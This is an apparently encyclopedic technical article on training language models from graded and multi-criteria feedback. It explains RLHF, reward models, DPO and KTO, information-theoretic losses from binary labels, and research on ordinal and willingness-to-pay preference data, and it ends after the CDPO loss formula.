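# Graded and multi-criteria feedback for aligning language models: scores in place of binary labels

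## How feedback becomes a training signal

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns from a vast body of writing which token tends to come next. A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to give dangerous advice. The further training that aims at such qualities is usually called alignment, and much of it relies on feedback. People, other models or automatic checks judge a model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses that were judged good more likely. In most methods the judgement can take only two values. A response is acceptable or not, it beats a rival or loses to it, or a solution passes its tests or fails. Graded and multi-criteria feedback replaces these binary labels with scores, either one for the whole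 response or one for each desired quality.

The standard pipeline dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team first trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This model then produced several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked them, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses in place of human judges, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the probability of responses that scored highly. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used the same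 method for ChatGPT, with small changes in data collection. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model being trained is called the policy because, for each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses.

### One prompt, four judgements

Suppose a user with a headache asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and the policy samples two responses. One gives the correct limit, four grams in 24 hours, in one brusque line. The other sympathises, recommends rest and water, and gives the limit as eight grams, a dose that can cause liver failure. A judge can record an opinion of the two responses in at least four ways (the scores here are invented).

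| Kind of judgement | Curt, accurate answer | Friendly, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | desirable | undesirable |
| Pairwise comparison | preferred | not preferred |
| Overall score, 1 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| One score per criterion, 1 to 7 | accuracy 7, friendliness 2 | accuracy 1, friendliness 7 |

A binary label rates a single response, and "undesirable" can mean either a harmful dose or a clumsy sentence. A pairwise comparison records only which of two responses was preferred. If a curt answer with the correct dose beats one with a dangerous dose, the record looks the same as if it had beaten a copy of itself with a typo. The preferred answer may also be bad, since a judge comparing two wrong doses would still have to pick one. An overall score gives some indication of how far apart two answers are, but a judge who dislikes the curt tone might give both answers a four, and those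 scores wouldn't show that one of them is dangerous. Of these formats, only separate scores for each criterion preserve the reason for the verdict.

Developers can use fixed rules to convert detailed judgements into simpler ones. A weighted average turns criterion scores into an overall score, the sign of the difference between two overall scores gives a comparison, and a cut-off turns an overall score into a binary label. The detail lost in these steps cannot be recovered, and even converting a comparison into a label requires an assumption. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) present a method that trains a policy on binary labels. To get such labels from public datasets of comparisons, they counted every preferred response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they call naive.

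### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, including the many that no judge will ever see, and comparisons do not contain numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

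$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two responses' rewards is the log odds that the higher-reward response is preferred, so equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

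The reward model $r_\phi$ is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number; $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the collection. The loss is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the judges' verdicts. Suppose the reward model initially scores the friendly answer about paracetamol 1.5 and the curt one 0.5. The curt answer, which the judge preferred, trails by 1, so the implied probability of the judge's verdict is 27 per cent and the loss on this pair is 1.31. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise the curt answer's score relative to the friendly one's,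 and once the curt answer leads by 1, the loss falls to 0.31.

This formula has no term for how much better the winner is. The size of a learned gap depends indirectly on how consistently judges choose one kind of response over another across the dataset. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, but the team split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. A comparison between the best and worst responses therefore counted as much as one between the fourth and fifth.

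The verdicts are also noisy. The contractors who supplied training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models predicted the choices of the contractors in their training data 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6 per cent.

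### Raising the reward without drifting

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of the reinforcement-learning step as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

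The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$. In this formula $D$ supplies only prompts, since the policy writes the responses. The first term is the average reward of those responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage started. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses.

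In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times this log-ratio from each response's reward. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its reward drops by $2.3\beta$, or 0.23 points at $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to the responses it was trained on. If warm answers won most of the comparisons in the data, a policy trained without the penalty could keep making its answers warmer than any the judges had read, whether or not the dose was still correct. The penalty also keeps responses varied, because a policy that only maximised reward would tend to collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

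The objective accepts a reward from any rule that returns a number, so a score could in principle be used directly. The main alternative to comparisons in current use, however, is another binary signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in mathematics and programming, a program can check whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this training on verifiable rewards as a third stage, after imitation of good answers and training on preferences. The open Tülu 3 recipe, for instance, used about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the developers combined verifiable rewards with reward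 models for general preferences.

The classic algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. It keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and instead compares each sampled response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

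### Skipping the reward model: the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal by a shorter route. The objective with its drift penalty has a known best solution, in which $r$ may be any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ takes the probabilities of the reference model and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the results add up to one, and because it runs over every possible response it is too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

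$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term is the same for all responses to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two such responses, so the term cancels. (For the same reason, adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.) Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and inserting the expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

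$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more likely and negative when training has made it less likely. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the update is stronger the more the loser's implicit reward exceeds the winner's.

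At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair in the dataset has the same weight in the loss. The pair with the dangerous dose counts no more than a pair that differs by a comma. The weights diverge later, but they depend on how well the policy already orders each pair, not on how serious the difference between the responses is.

In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based training on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO became widely used only from late 2023, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning still performs better where developers have the resources for it, so what a judgement should contain matters for both methods.

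### Levels and criteria

"Richer feedback" can mean more levels in a judgement or more criteria. The two are easily confused because moving from a comparison to a set of scores usually changes both. An overall score from 1 to 100 has many levels but still mixes accuracy with tone, in proportions that even the judge may not know. A checklist that asks whether the dose is right, whether the answer mentions the liver and whether it is polite has only two levels per question, yet it would catch a friendly but inaccurate answer. Judges can also split a comparison by criterion, choosing which answer is more accurate and, separately, which is friendlier.

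The InstructGPT project collected both graded and binary judgements for evaluation. For each response, contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions, including whether the response made up facts, broke a constraint in the instruction or gave harmful advice. An earlier version of the form asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text, so the team replaced it with narrower yes/no questions.

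The reward model was trained on the rankings, so it received none of this detail. Criteria could conflict, for example when a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same two responses could therefore be ranked in opposite orders under the two instructions, and the ranking alone does not show which criterion decided it.

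Training on graded, multi-criteria feedback was still an open problem when Ethayarajh and colleagues published KTO. For scores, they suggested only a workaround, which was to treat responses above some threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and to give extreme scores more weight. They left it to future work to design objectives that use granular feedback such as a score, "especially when optimizing for multiple desiderata". This goal covers both graded scores and multiple criteria, but a method may well handle only one of them.

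*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports that developers still often reduce rich feedback to single rewards or pairs before training. Its analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, suggests that they may lose little by doing so, because an annotator's plain preference already carried most of the information needed to recover the majority's choice, and scores added only a modest amount. But the majority's choice records only which response won, so this test cannot measure how much better the winner was or on which criterion it won, which scores are meant to show.

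## How much information a two-way label discards

The information a two-way label discards about a single quality can be calculated exactly under simple assumptions. Suppose a response has true quality $\theta$, and each judge's impression of it, $X$, is drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. A judge who gives a score reports $X$ itself. With a two-way label, the judge reports only whether $X$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the lowest quality that counts as desirable.

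Fisher information measures how sharply such reports pin down $\theta$:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(\text{report}\mid\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The Fisher information $I$ in one judgement of a response's quality $\theta$ is large when a small change in $\theta$ would noticeably change what judges report. With $n$ independent judgements, the best estimates of $\theta$ have a variance of about $1/(nI)$, so a format with half the information needs twice as many judgements for the same precision.

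For a score, the derivative inside the brackets is $X-\theta$. Its mean square is the variance of the impressions, so each score carries one unit of information. For a binary label, the chance of a "yes" is $\Phi(d)$, where $d=\theta-t$ is the distance from the threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance changes with $\theta$ at the rate $\varphi(d)$, the height of the bell curve at $d$. The information in a yes/no outcome is the square of this rate divided by the outcome's variance:

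$$I_{\text{label}} = \frac{\varphi(d)^2}{\Phi(d)\,\big(1-\Phi(d)\big)}$$

When the threshold equals the true quality, $\varphi(0)=0.399$ and half the judges say yes, so the result is $0.159/0.25 = 2/\pi$, or about 0.64. The result falls quickly as the threshold moves away from the true quality in either direction.

| Distance from threshold (standard deviations) | Judges in the majority | Information kept | Labels needed to match 100 scores |
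|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 763 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

Two-way labels reveal the least about differences in quality when nearly all judges agree. For example, if one answer allows eight grams of paracetamol and another allows five, and nearly every judge marks both as undesirable, the labels cannot show which is more dangerous. Training datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same response, but a reward model combines evidence from similar responses, so the same limit still roughly applies.

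The 64 per cent figure is the upper limit for any one-bit report on a normal variable. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) proved that even if each bit may depend on all the earlier ones, an estimator needs at least $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many samples as one that sees the full values. It also gave a method that reaches this limit by moving the threshold towards the current estimate after every report. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) showed that adjusting the threshold once is enough. A fixed standard of "desirable" is never adjusted, so as a policy improves during training, its responses may end up far above the threshold.

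The same formula applies to pairwise comparisons. The judge reports only the sign of the gap between two impressions, and that gap has a variance of 2 if the impressions are independent. A comparison keeps 64 per cent of the information that two scores would give about the gap if the responses are equally good, and 13 per cent if they are 2.8 points apart on the same scale.

### The cost of dichotomising

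*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how much information psychologists lose when they split a graded variable into "high" and "low" before testing whether it is related to another variable. If two normally distributed variables have correlation $r$, splitting one of them at the mean reduces the correlation to $0.798r$, so the share of variance explained falls to 0.637 of its original value. (The abstract gives 0.647, which does not match the paper's derivation.) Splitting at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the mean leaves 0.581, 0.439 and 0.269 of the original explained variance, respectively.

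These figures match the Fisher calculation because Cohen's multiplier is the square root of the same expression, although his spread is between people rather than between judges' impressions of one response. Cohen also expressed the loss as a reduction in sample size. With a true correlation of 0.3 and 80 cases, a standard significance test detects the relationship 78 per cent of the time. After a split at the mean, it does so 57 per cent of the time, the same rate as with 50 unsplit cases. Splitting one standard deviation from the mean loses the equivalent of 55 per cent of the cases, and splitting both variables at their means loses 60 per cent. Cohen noted that real data are never exactly normal and that the multipliers may be up to 15 per cent higher in practice.

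Some researchers defended splitting scales in two by arguing that their measurements were too crude to justify a fine scale. Cohen called this a misconception, because a split keeps the original measurement error and adds more error from the coarse categories. Altman and Royston (2006) gave medical researchers similar advice in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*. They wrote that splitting at the median loses the equivalent of a third of the data, and that it makes people just either side of the cut-off look very different when they are very similar.

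### The return from extra levels

A scale does not need many levels to recover most of the loss. For a scale with several levels, the information kept is the share of the variance in impressions that lies between levels, as opposed to within them. If level $k$ covers impressions between the cut-offs $a_{k-1}$ and $a_k$, measured from $\theta$, and judges choose it with probability $P_k$, then

$$I_{\text{levels}} = \sum_k \frac{\big(\varphi(a_{k-1})-\varphi(a_k)\big)^2}{P_k}$$

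Three levels with cut-offs 0.61 standard deviations either side of the true quality keep 81 per cent of the information. With the best cut-offs, four levels keep 88 per cent, five keep 92 and seven keep 96. Going from two levels to three adds 17 percentage points, the fourth level adds seven and the fifth adds four. Altman and Royston also observed that with four or five groups "the loss of information can be quite small".

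The cut-offs matter less than the number of levels. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, a survey of research practice, notes that for normal data it is more efficient to make the central groups larger than the outer ones. But by the formula above, five equally common levels still keep 90 per cent of the information, two percentage points less than the best arrangement.

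Extra levels help most with responses far from the centre of the scale. For a response whose true quality lies two standard deviations from the centre, the best five-level scale keeps about 56 per cent of the information, compared with 13 per cent for a binary label with its threshold at the same centre.

### When scores are noisier than labels

A judge who answers a yes/no question directly may never form a score, so it may be wrong to treat the label as a coarser report of the same impression, as this section has done so far. Scoring may also introduce errors that a yes/no answer avoids. For example, one judge may treat 5 out of 7 as high praise while another gives it to anything adequate.

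Suppose that scoring adds independent error with variance $v$ to the original variance of 1. Each score then carries $1/(1+v)$ units of information, while a label with its threshold at the true quality still carries $2/\pi$. The two are equal when

$$\frac{1}{1+v} = \frac{2}{\pi}, \qquad v = \frac{\pi}{2}-1 \approx 0.57$$

Scoring can therefore add 57 per cent to the variance, or 25 per cent to the standard deviation, before the label becomes the better choice. A five-level scale, which retains 92 per cent of the information, breaks even at about 45 per cent added variance, and a three-level scale at about 27 per cent. These figures assume that the threshold is where the label retains the most information. If the threshold is one standard deviation from that point, a continuous score breaks even at 128 per cent added variance, and at two standard deviations, 660 per cent.

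Binary labels can provide more information than scores for the same budget if a yes/no answer costs less than two-thirds as much as an equally noisy score and the threshold is well placed. Even when labels carry less information, training on them does not necessarily produce a worse policy. KTO, which learns only from binary labels, matched DPO in tests by KTO's developers.

There is evidence that people make more errors when they score items than when they compare them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. The team converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven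 tasks. When workers judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17 per cent for direct comparisons and 46 per cent for converted scores. The median time was 84 seconds for workers who compared and 305 seconds for those who gave numbers.

The data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no manipulation of data can add information, does not guarantee that scores are at least as good as comparisons. It would apply if people compared two items by scoring each and subtracting, but Shah and colleagues pointed out that comparing is a separate mental task with its own errors.

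Two of the seven tasks resemble judging chatbot responses: rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results. The difference was smaller in these tasks, at 29 against 31 per cent for the taglines and 22 against 27 for the search results. Neither task had a known right answer, so the error rate measured how often workers disagreed. The conversion also discarded how far apart the scores were, so a lower error rate alone does not make comparisons the better choice. Shah and colleagues proved that estimation error shrinks at the same rate with more data in either format, so the choice depends on how noisy each format is. Their bounds for comparisons are too wide to give the exact point at which the two formats perform equally well. They recommend measuring the noise of both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

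### Rankings that improved without the grades

In graded comparisons, judges also state how strongly they prefer the winner. More surprisingly, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) showed in *When Less Is More* that discarding the stated strength can produce a more accurate ranking. They derived the binary data from the graded data, so the advantage cannot come from judges finding a binary question easier to answer than a graded one.

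Their model gives each comparison a value $Y$ between $-K$ and $K$, excluding zero. The sign shows which item won and the size shows by how many levels. If $\gamma$ is the true gap in quality between the items, then

$$P(Y=k) \;\propto\; e^{\,g(\mathrm{sign}(k)\,\gamma)}\; e^{\,\psi(k)}$$

where $g$ is an increasing function and $\psi$, which is the same for $k$ and $-k$, sets how common each strength is. The estimator is a simple count. For graded data it adds up the values of $Y$ for each item, so a win by four levels counts four times as much as a win by one. For binary data it adds up wins and losses.

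Xu and colleagues proved that, as the number of comparisons grows, the expected ranking error of the binary count becomes negligible relative to that of the graded count. The binary count's advantage is greater when the strengths have a low signal-to-noise ratio (their squared mean divided by their variance). This ratio reflects how erratically judges use the strength levels and does not depend on how often they pick the wrong winner. In one of the paper's simulations, with four strength levels, the ratio was 4.55 in one setting and 3.57 in another. For closely matched items, the paper's formulas imply that the graded count would need about 22 per cent more comparisons to match the binary count in the first setting and about 28 per cent more in the second.

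The result depends heavily on the model. The first factor in the equation depends only on which response won, and the second only on the strength, so the stated strength is independent of the true gap in quality. Judges in this model say "much better" as often about two nearly identical responses as about one that recommends a safe dose and one that recommends a lethal dose. The strengths therefore contain no information about quality, and weighting the count by them only adds noise. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, would give the same ranking with or without the strengths.

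To motivate the model, Xu and colleagues plotted how often margins of each size occur in basketball results, film ratings and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated chatbot answers. Large margins were rarer than small ones in all three. But the plots pool every pair, so they do not show whether larger margins occur between items that are further apart.

The paper also reports a test on real film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. For pairs of popular films, the team added up either the rating differences or just their signs in 70 per cent of the comparisons, then used the total to predict which film each remaining user would prefer. Using the signs gave better predictions, and the improvement was highly statistically significant. But the test favours signs because its target is a binary choice. If 60 users slightly prefer one film and 40 strongly prefer the other, the sum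 of differences may favour the second film, but predicting the first will be right more often.

### Reward models that improved with the grades

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, reached the opposite conclusion under a different assumption. They define ordinal feedback as a label $Z$ from a fixed set of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which stands for the probability that the first response is better. Binary feedback uses only 0 and 1. A five-level scale might use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 0.75 for "slightly better". The reward model then minimises

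$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. With $Z=1$ this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which always favours a wider gap. With $Z=0.75$ the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, so "slightly better" asks the model for a moderate difference.

The theory assumes that labels are unbiased, meaning that for every pair of responses, the average label equals the share of the whole population that prefers the first response. If 80 per cent prefer it, judges who can choose 0, 0.5 or 1 could satisfy the assumption by choosing 0.5 ("same") 40 per cent of the time and 1 ("better") 60 per cent of the time. These labels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for binary labels with the same average. To make real labels fit the assumption, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of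 people would prefer the response.

With unlimited data, binary and graded labels with the same average lead to the same reward model, because the loss is linear in $Z$. The benefit of graded labels appears when data are finite. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and so bounds how far performance on new data can fall below performance in training. The main theorem shows that, under the unbiasedness assumption, graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones, but it does not quantify any reduction.

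The team measured the size of the effect using reward models built on Llama and Gemma language models of one and two billion parameters. The training data had only binary labels, so the team used a much larger reward model to assign each pair a preference probability, then sampled labels of each kind from that probability. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a test set that differs from the training data.

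| Labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the third level, much as the Fisher calculation would suggest. On held-out data from the training distribution, the differences were half a percentage point or less, about the size of the variation between runs. With a hinge loss instead, moving from binary to five-level labels raised the Llama model's RewardBench score by 0.8 points, down from 4.3 with the original loss.

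A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs constant. Including some ties raised accuracy on familiar data by up to 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench rose in some cases and fell in others. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

The sampling procedure in these experiments guaranteed unbiased labels, so the results show what happens with such labels but not whether human judges supply them.

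### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers make incompatible assumptions about what a grade contains. Liu and colleagues treat a binary label as a random draw based on the graded label, so a pair graded 0.75 is labelled 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. Under this assumption, binarising adds noise. Xu and colleagues model a graded label as a binary label multiplied by an unrelated number, so binarising removes noise.

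Changing the numbers assigned to the grades cannot reconcile the models. If strength is independent of the true gap, any win recorded as less than 1, or any loss recorded as more than 0, shifts the average away from the share of people who prefer the response. The unbiasedness assumption then holds across pairs only if the feedback is binary, with every win recorded as 1 and every loss as 0.

Repeated judgements of the same pairs could help to show which model is closer to real judgements. If the pairs in which one judge calls a response "much better" are also those on which other judges agree about the winner, the grades carry information about the gap. Neither paper runs this test on human grades of chatbot responses.

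Human grades may also fit neither model. If two answers differ only by a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean version but say it is only slightly better. A score of 0.75 would understate how widely people agree, while a score of 1 would hide how little the difference matters.

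## Strength of preference and trade-offs between prompts

Collecting more comparisons can remove doubt about which of two responses judges prefer, but it does not show how strongly they prefer it. The strength matters because training rarely improves a policy on every prompt at once. An update that makes medical answers safer may make poems duller, so the training method needs a way to weigh the gain against the loss.

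### Two models that differ on two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons of responses cannot settle trade-offs between prompts. They assume a single person, most naturally the developer, who has preferences over whole models. A training method receives the set of models that training could reach, called the feasible set, and comparisons that each record which response to a single prompt this person prefers. The theorem states that no method picks the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every possible developer, however many comparisons it receives.

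The proof uses two models that behave identically except on two prompts. Model A gives the correct dose limit for paracetamol and model B gives a dangerous one, but B writes a better birthday poem. Two developers both prefer A's medical answer and B's poem. One runs a health service and wants model A, while the other sells greeting cards and wants model B. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only these comparisons will treat them identically and give at least one of them the wrong model.

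Whitfill and Slocum also work out what the method would need to know. If the developer's preferences satisfy four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), some reward function $r$ represents them, and the value of a model is

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

A second reward function $r'$ represents the same preferences only if

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a>0$$

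The constant $b(x)$ may differ between prompts, but the multiplier $a$ must be the same for all of them. Comparisons within prompts constrain the rewards much less. For example, multiplying the rewards on the medical prompt by 100 while leaving those on the poem unchanged alters no comparison within either prompt, but it may change which model is best.

### The scope of the theorem

This is a worst-case result. If one feasible model gives the better response to every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. There would be no trade-offs if training could set the response to each prompt separately, but a network has limited capacity and the drift penalty limits how far it can move. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking 100 validation pairs through an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the pairs had a higher loss at the end than at the start. This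 fits their account, although the loss on a held-out pair can also rise because the pair was mislabelled.

The paper's abstract rules out all algorithms that use only ordinal comparisons, but the proof doesn't cover all of them. A comparison of two whole models is also ordinal, and asking the two developers which model they prefer would tell them apart. Comparisons of lotteries can also reveal a numerical scale. *The ordinal utility argument against effective altruism*, a forum post, recounts John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 argument that rankings which obey certain axioms behave like a cardinal utility function. Suppose a developer is indifferent between an update that certainly improves the poem and one that has a 1 per cent chance of correcting the dose. This ranking alone implies that correcting the dose is worth 100 times as much to the developer as improving the poem.

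The lottery has to involve both prompts. Lotteries over responses to the medical question alone would give a scale only for that question, and the two developers in the proof could agree on all of those lotteries.

The forum post also presents the usual objection, the Allais paradox, in which people's choices among gambles violate the axioms, leading critics to conclude that such choices cannot support cardinal numbers. The objection applies equally to the reward function above, which rests on the same independence axiom. A more practical drawback of comparing whole models is the time it takes. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller may need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

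### How large the loss can be

The theorem does not quantify the loss from a wrong choice. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, a ratio from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any feasible policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

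In their model, the pretrained network already contains $m$ strategies for answering, and further training only teaches it which strategy to use for which prompts. The network cannot tell all prompts apart, so it must often use one strategy for many of them. For any such network and any method that learns from comparisons, there are utilities for which distortion is at least of order $\sqrt{m}$. This holds even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons and no disagreement between judges. Like the first theorem, this result does not show how often real tasks have such utilities.

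Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning is one such task. A model that stops to check and correct its work wastes words on easy problems but may get hard ones right that it would otherwise get wrong. A strategy that loses narrowly on many prompts and wins by a wide margin on a few does badly if every win counts the same. The team took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. However, both answers were always correct, so the experiment measured only the narrow losses.

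### Strength inferred from choice frequencies

RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model to infer the strength of a preference from how often judges choose one response over another. This inference is sound if judges make more mistakes when the responses are closer in quality, and if the logistic function describes how the error rate depends on the difference in quality.

Whitfill and Slocum give two cases in which win rates fail to measure strength of preference. Nearly every judge will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both win rates are close to 100 per cent, so the model assigns both improvements the same value. A win rate reflects how easily judges can see which response is better, and even a trivial difference can be easy to see.

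Choice frequencies can also mislead when judges do make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues consider a variant of the Bradley-Terry model in which a response with utility $u_1$ beats one with utility $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then give a win rate of 75 per cent, and so do utilities of 0.03 and 0.01, although the difference in utility is 30 times smaller. Under this rule the worst-case distortion is of order $m$. A developer who wants to infer strength of preference from choice frequencies therefore has to know which rule judges follow, and Zhao and colleagues consider such rules mostly unverifiable.

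### Asking for a price

The alternative is to ask judges directly how strong their preferences are, though not every comparison needs a strength rating. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier voting theory result in which a number of cardinal questions proportional to $\log^2 m$ keeps distortion below a constant.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for their willingness to pay, a measure economists use to value goods without a market price. A labeller ranks the better of two responses first and enters the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. Money has two advantages over a rating scale here: five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, and the same unit applies to prompts about medicine and poetry.

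The team collected over 25,000 such judgements on prompts and responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The five labellers were undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who earned about $15 an hour. They informally estimated that giving a price took only roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than giving a plain comparison.

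To train on the prices, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss to a squared error and called the result Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - s\Big)^2\Big]$$

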